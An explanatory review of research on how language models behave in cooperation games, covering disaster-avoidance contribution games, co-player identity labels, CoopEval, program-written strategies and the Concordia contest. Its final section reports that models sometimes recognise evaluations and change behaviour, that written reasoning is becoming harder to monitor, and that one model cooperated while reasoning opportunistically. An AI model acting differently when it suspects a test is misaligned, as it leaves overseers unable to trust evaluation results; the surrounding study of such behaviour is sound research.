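At 10% risk, a player who contributes 20 units has an expected payoff 16 units lower than a player in a group that gives nothing. But a cautious player might reasonably prefer a guaranteed 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. Gemini's steady contributions could therefore come from a fixed habit or from strong risk aversion.

Caution cannot explain contributions when the risk is zero. A player then loses every unit they contribute, with no effect on anyone else. Game theorists call such a move dominated, because another move earns more whatever the other players do. Contributions are also dominated once the pool is full or the remaining rounds cannot fill it. The exception is when the pool cannot be filled and disaster is certain, because players then lose everything whether or not they contribute.

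A low score is more ambiguous. Suppose a player gives 2 units in every round beside five players who give nothing. At 90% risk its expected payoff is 2, but its early contributions might have been a sensible attempt to get the others to join in. Once the target is out of reach, further contributions cannot help the group, so neither that aim nor generosity explains them.

A model can make a dominated move by mistake. The prompt in this game lists past contributions but not their total, so a model has to add them up to find out whether the pool is full. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that arithmetic errors may explain some of the late payments. Such errors are much less likely to explain late payments at zero risk, where the player does not need to know the total.

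### Five scripted partners

In another 1,000 games, each model played with five identical scripted partners, at risks from 10% to 90%. The researchers found the best response to each kind of partner by checking every possible sequence of the model's ten moves.

| What each partner gives per round | Best response |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | Nothing, because the target is out of reach |
| Always 2 | Nothing if the risk is below 50%, and 20 in total if it is above |
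| Always 4 | Nothing, because the partners fill the pool by themselves |
| 2 at first, then the permitted amount nearest to the others' last average | The same as with partners who always give 2 |

The copying partners always contribute 2. If the model gives nothing, each of them averages four contributions of 2 and one of 0 to get 1.6, then rounds to the nearest permitted amount, which is 2.

The models played only 186 of the 1,000 games optimally, and in all 186 the fair share was a best response. In 700 of the games the only best response was to contribute nothing, and no model did so in any of them. The models evidently played optimally only when their usual contribution happened to be a best response.

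This standard is demanding, because nobody told the models that their partners were scripted, and a player may need a few rounds to find out how the others behave. The amount the models gave after the outcome was settled is fairer evidence. With partners who give nothing, the outcome is usually settled after the sixth round, since the last four rounds can add at most 96 units. The table shows the average number of units each model contributed per game.

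| Model | After settlement, partners always give 0 | After settlement, partners always give 4 | Before settlement, partners always give 0 | Before settlement, partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.1 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 14.2 |
| Gemini | 0.2 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| GPT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen | 12.1 | 8.1 | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| Grok | 11.1 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 16.7 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT almost completely stopped contributing once doing so was useless, so they were not simply repeating a fixed move. Qwen and Grok kept contributing. GPT also gave little when its partners were generous. Qwen gave more in total with partners who gave nothing (29.9 units) than with partners who gave the maximum (20.4).

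The models responded to their partners much more than to the risk. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across the games with fixed-amount partners. The risk, including any difference in its effect between partners, explained at most 5%. If the models had played best responses, the risk would have explained half.

Qwen's habit of skipping the last round also made some mixed groups miss the target. In 1,500 further games, the researchers put two models in each group. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but five copies of Gemini and one of Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games, so Gemini's results with copies of itself were a poor guide to how it would do with one unfamiliar player. The Gemini players contributed exactly their fair share, which left the group short when Qwen stopped contributing. Claude players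 tended to give slightly more than necessary, so their groups could still reach the target with a Qwen player.

### What changes when the prompt states a goal

Huynh and colleagues then tested whether the models' contributions came from the wording of the prompt. Deleting the hints at an equal split did not reduce any model's contributions. Replacing loaded words such as "disaster" with neutral ones made little difference for most models. Finally, the researchers kept the neutral wording and added that the player was in a paid experiment and cared only about its own final cash payoff.

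| Model | Zero risk, no goal stated | Zero risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When told to maximise their own payoff, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk. They could therefore recognise a pointless contribution, so a lack of skill does not explain why they had made so many without a stated goal. More likely, they had treated filling the pool as the task. I would hesitate to call this goal misgeneralization, since the researchers had not yet told them to maximise their payoff.

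With the goal stated, only GPT adjusted its contributions to the size of the risk, going from little at 10% to the fair share at 90%. Claude and Gemini contributed the same at both levels, which could again be caution. Grok gave almost everything in all conditions, so an unstated goal is not enough to explain its behaviour.

The researchers also asked the models, in separate calls, whether giving 2 units every round and reaching the target would earn more on average than giving nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions in the game hardly changed. This does not prove they were acting against their judgement, because a cautious player could know which plan earns more on average and still choose the safer one.

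The goal experiment tested only one wording. It also used only copies of the same model as co-players, so we do not know whether models with a stated goal would respond better to scripted partners. No version told players to maximise the group's payoff, so any clear goal, not just a selfish one, might have had the same effect. All the results come from five models playing one game in English, with ten games per condition.

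### Telling a model that it is playing itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, varied what models were told about their co-player's identity. Two models played a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, each model received 10 points and could contribute any number of them to a pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. Each point contributed returned 0.8 to each player, so the contributor lost 0.2 points while the two players' combined total rose by 0.6.

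The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3-235B. They told each model that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. The prompt also told the model to put collective welfare first, told it to put its own payoff first, or did neither. They ran 100 games for each combination of prompts and co-player labels.

In a second experiment, the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped asking for reasoning before each move and repeating the co-player's identity every round. The table shows how much a model's average contribution per round changed when its co-player was said to share its name.

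| Model | Both told to be collective, first experiment | Second experiment | Both told to be selfish, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first experiment, every model except Llama showed a gap of two to three points in the opening round. The players had no history at that point, so the label must have caused the gap. Later rounds are harder to interpret because both players had received the new label and each was also reacting to the other's changed behaviour.

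A selfish player may have good reason to contribute more if it thinks it is playing a copy of itself. If the copy makes the same choice, each player earns 16 by contributing everything and 10 by contributing nothing. The label may therefore have changed what the models believed about their partners rather than what they were trying to achieve. The drop among models told to be collective is harder to explain, since a full contribution maximises the total in any single round, whoever the partner is. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of defection.

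The effects were much smaller in the second experiment, and some changed direction. The researchers had changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change was responsible. The repeated reminders may have made the models suspicious. In one game of the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 complained about receiving a seventh reminder about the rules and its opponent.

In a third experiment, models actually played with copies of themselves, in groups of four. Claude Sonnet 4, when instructed to be collective, contributed up to about 2.5 points more if it was told that the others were copies, whereas in the first experiment the same label had lowered its contributions. The name given to a co-player can evidently matter, but its effect depends heavily on the setting. If a tester replaces a copy with a different model and also announces the change, the result mixes the effect of the new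 behaviour with that of the new name. Testing every combination of real co-player and stated name would separate the two effects.

### Partners who stay and partners who change

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, a smaller Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and gave them all the same goal of maximising their own points. The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted to defect. The researchers ran every match-up three times and rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

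| Arrangement | Average payoff across models |
|---|---|
| One round only | 0.07 |
| Many rounds with the same co-players | 0.59 |
| New co-players each round, with a record of their past moves | 0.32 |
| The same, with a record of their past co-players' moves too | 0.23 |
| A mediator that can play on the models' behalf | 0.70 |
| Contracts that set payments between players | 0.80 |

In single rounds, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time, which served the goal they were given, so these models had no general habit of cooperating. The contrast with the disaster game fits the idea that models contribute by default when they aren't given a goal, although the two studies used different models and games.

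Repeating a game gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate, because its partner can retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 3. Suppose a partner cooperates until the first defection and never again, and each round is followed by another with probability *δ*. Always cooperating is at least as good as defecting from the start if

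$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds when *δ* is at least 0.5. The researchers tried values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and found that the models' cooperation with a regular partner hardly changed. This could look like a fixed habit, but cooperating is the better choice with such a partner at all three values. Trying 0.4, where defecting pays more, would be a better test.

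The average payoff fell by almost half or more when co-players changed every round. The models used the records they saw, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against players who had just defected. They also cooperated less with players who had just cooperated than with players who had no record yet. However, players lack a record only at the start, so the difference may reflect a decline in cooperation over time.

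Cooperation is harder to sustain when co-players change, because a defector's next partner has to punish it on someone else's behalf, so not all of the drop reflects a failure to adapt to strangers. Full cooperation is still possible in theory, but so is universal defection, and a model surrounded by defectors earns most by defecting too. The averages are also uncertain by about 0.10 to 0.14.

Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most. With repeated play, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99. The models' behaviour in each match-up stayed the same, so the increase came from the changing mix of co-players.

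### Testing a strategy on every possible history

Even a long series of games covers only a few of the situations a model could face. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided this limit by having models write their strategies as programs. Each model was told to be either collective or selfish (or one of several synonyms). It then described a strategy in words and turned it into code. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 programs for three games.

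Players in these games either cooperate or defect in each round, and see only how many others cooperated in the previous one. With four players, that number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. A program that is about to move in the seventh round could therefore face 4<sup>6</sup>, or 4,096, different histories. Counting the earlier rounds as well gives

$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + 4^3 + 4^4 + 4^5 + 4^6 = 5461$$

The researchers ran every program on all 5,461 histories, 30 times each because some programs make random choices. This gives a complete record of how a program responds to its co-players in games of this size. For example, a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only if somebody else just did look identical in a group of cooperators, but their records differ.

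The table shows the average cooperation rates of the collective and selfish programs. In this version of the disaster game, at least half the players must cooperate in each round. In the third game, players harvest a shared resource that can run out.

| Model | Public goods: collective / selfish | Disaster game: collective / selfish | Shared resource: collective / selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
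| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

The instruction had a large effect, but the resulting programs differed between models. In the public goods game, Gemini's collective programs were closest to a rule that cooperates only if all three other players cooperated in the previous round. Claude's and GPT's were closer to a rule that needs only one other cooperator. Both rules respond to co-players, but a single defector stops the first from cooperating.

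An average over all histories can also be misleading, because three quarters of them belong to the last round. A program that always cooperates until the last round and then defects has a cooperation rate of only 25%. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish programs cooperated far more than those from other models in every round except the last, but their average of 14% makes the difference look much smaller than it was.

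The method tests the program a model wrote, which may behave differently from the model choosing its moves one at a time. Even a complete record for four players also can't establish what happens in larger groups. Gemini's programs managed the shared resource well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 they achieved only about half the possible welfare, even when all of them were collective.

### A contest for agents that talk

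The 2024 successor to the Melting Pot contest tested language-model agents in situations where they could negotiate and persuade. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, published in December 2025, analyses the results. All 25 teams had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They submitted only the code around it, which could organise its memory, do calculations or break a decision into steps. Differences between entries therefore came from this code.

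The situations included friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over prices, workers deciding whether to strike, and villages negotiating an alliance against raiders. As in Melting Pot, copies of the tested agent made up the majority in some scenarios, while in others a single copy joined a group of other agents. Teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested their agents on 14 held-out ones with different co-players, places, times and group sizes.

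The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in each scenario and 1 is the highest. The highest score may be impossible to achieve with some co-players, so the comparison with a baseline agent designed to act rationally is more useful. Only five agents did significantly better than this baseline. Scores were between 10 and 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

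Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios. The participants may have fitted their code too closely to the practice co-players, but the settings also changed, so the contest cannot show how much of the drop was due to unfamiliar co-players.

Some failures came from the shared model, Gemma 2, which sometimes produced irrelevant output. Some agents' actions also did not match the strategy in their code, so an agent might have had a sensible plan for dealing with strangers that the model failed to carry out. Gemma 2 is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what those models could do with the same code.

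### What if the model suspects a test?

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic says its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thinks they may do this more often than researchers can detect.

Researchers often look for such suspicions in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this may become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

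Tests with co-players are easy to recognise because the prisoner's dilemma is famous and few real partners contribute exactly 4 units in every round. If a model treats every game as a test, comparing partners still shows how it responds to them under test conditions, although it may act differently elsewhere. The problem is worse if the model treats only games with the scripted partner as tests. Its behaviour then changes with the partner because of the signs of a test, and the researcher may wrongly attribute the change to the partner's moves.

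One way to check is to keep the co-players the same and change only the signs of a test. Huynh and colleagues partly did this with a neutral prompt that removed the dilemma's name and the loaded words. At low and high risk, four of the five models contributed about as much as they had with the original prompt. But the neutral prompt still described an artificial game, so the models could easily have suspected a test in both versions. A stricter check would place the same choice inside an ordinary task, such as sharing a computing budget with other agents, and alter a realistic partner's behaviour for only one or two rounds.

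In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) scored models' moves, written reasoning and messages in 24 games. In some cases, a model cooperated while its reasoning was opportunistic, which its moves alone would not have shown. However, another language model scored the reasoning, and what a model writes may not be what led to its move. A researcher can test whether a model acts on opportunistic reasoning by giving it a partner that it could safely exploit.
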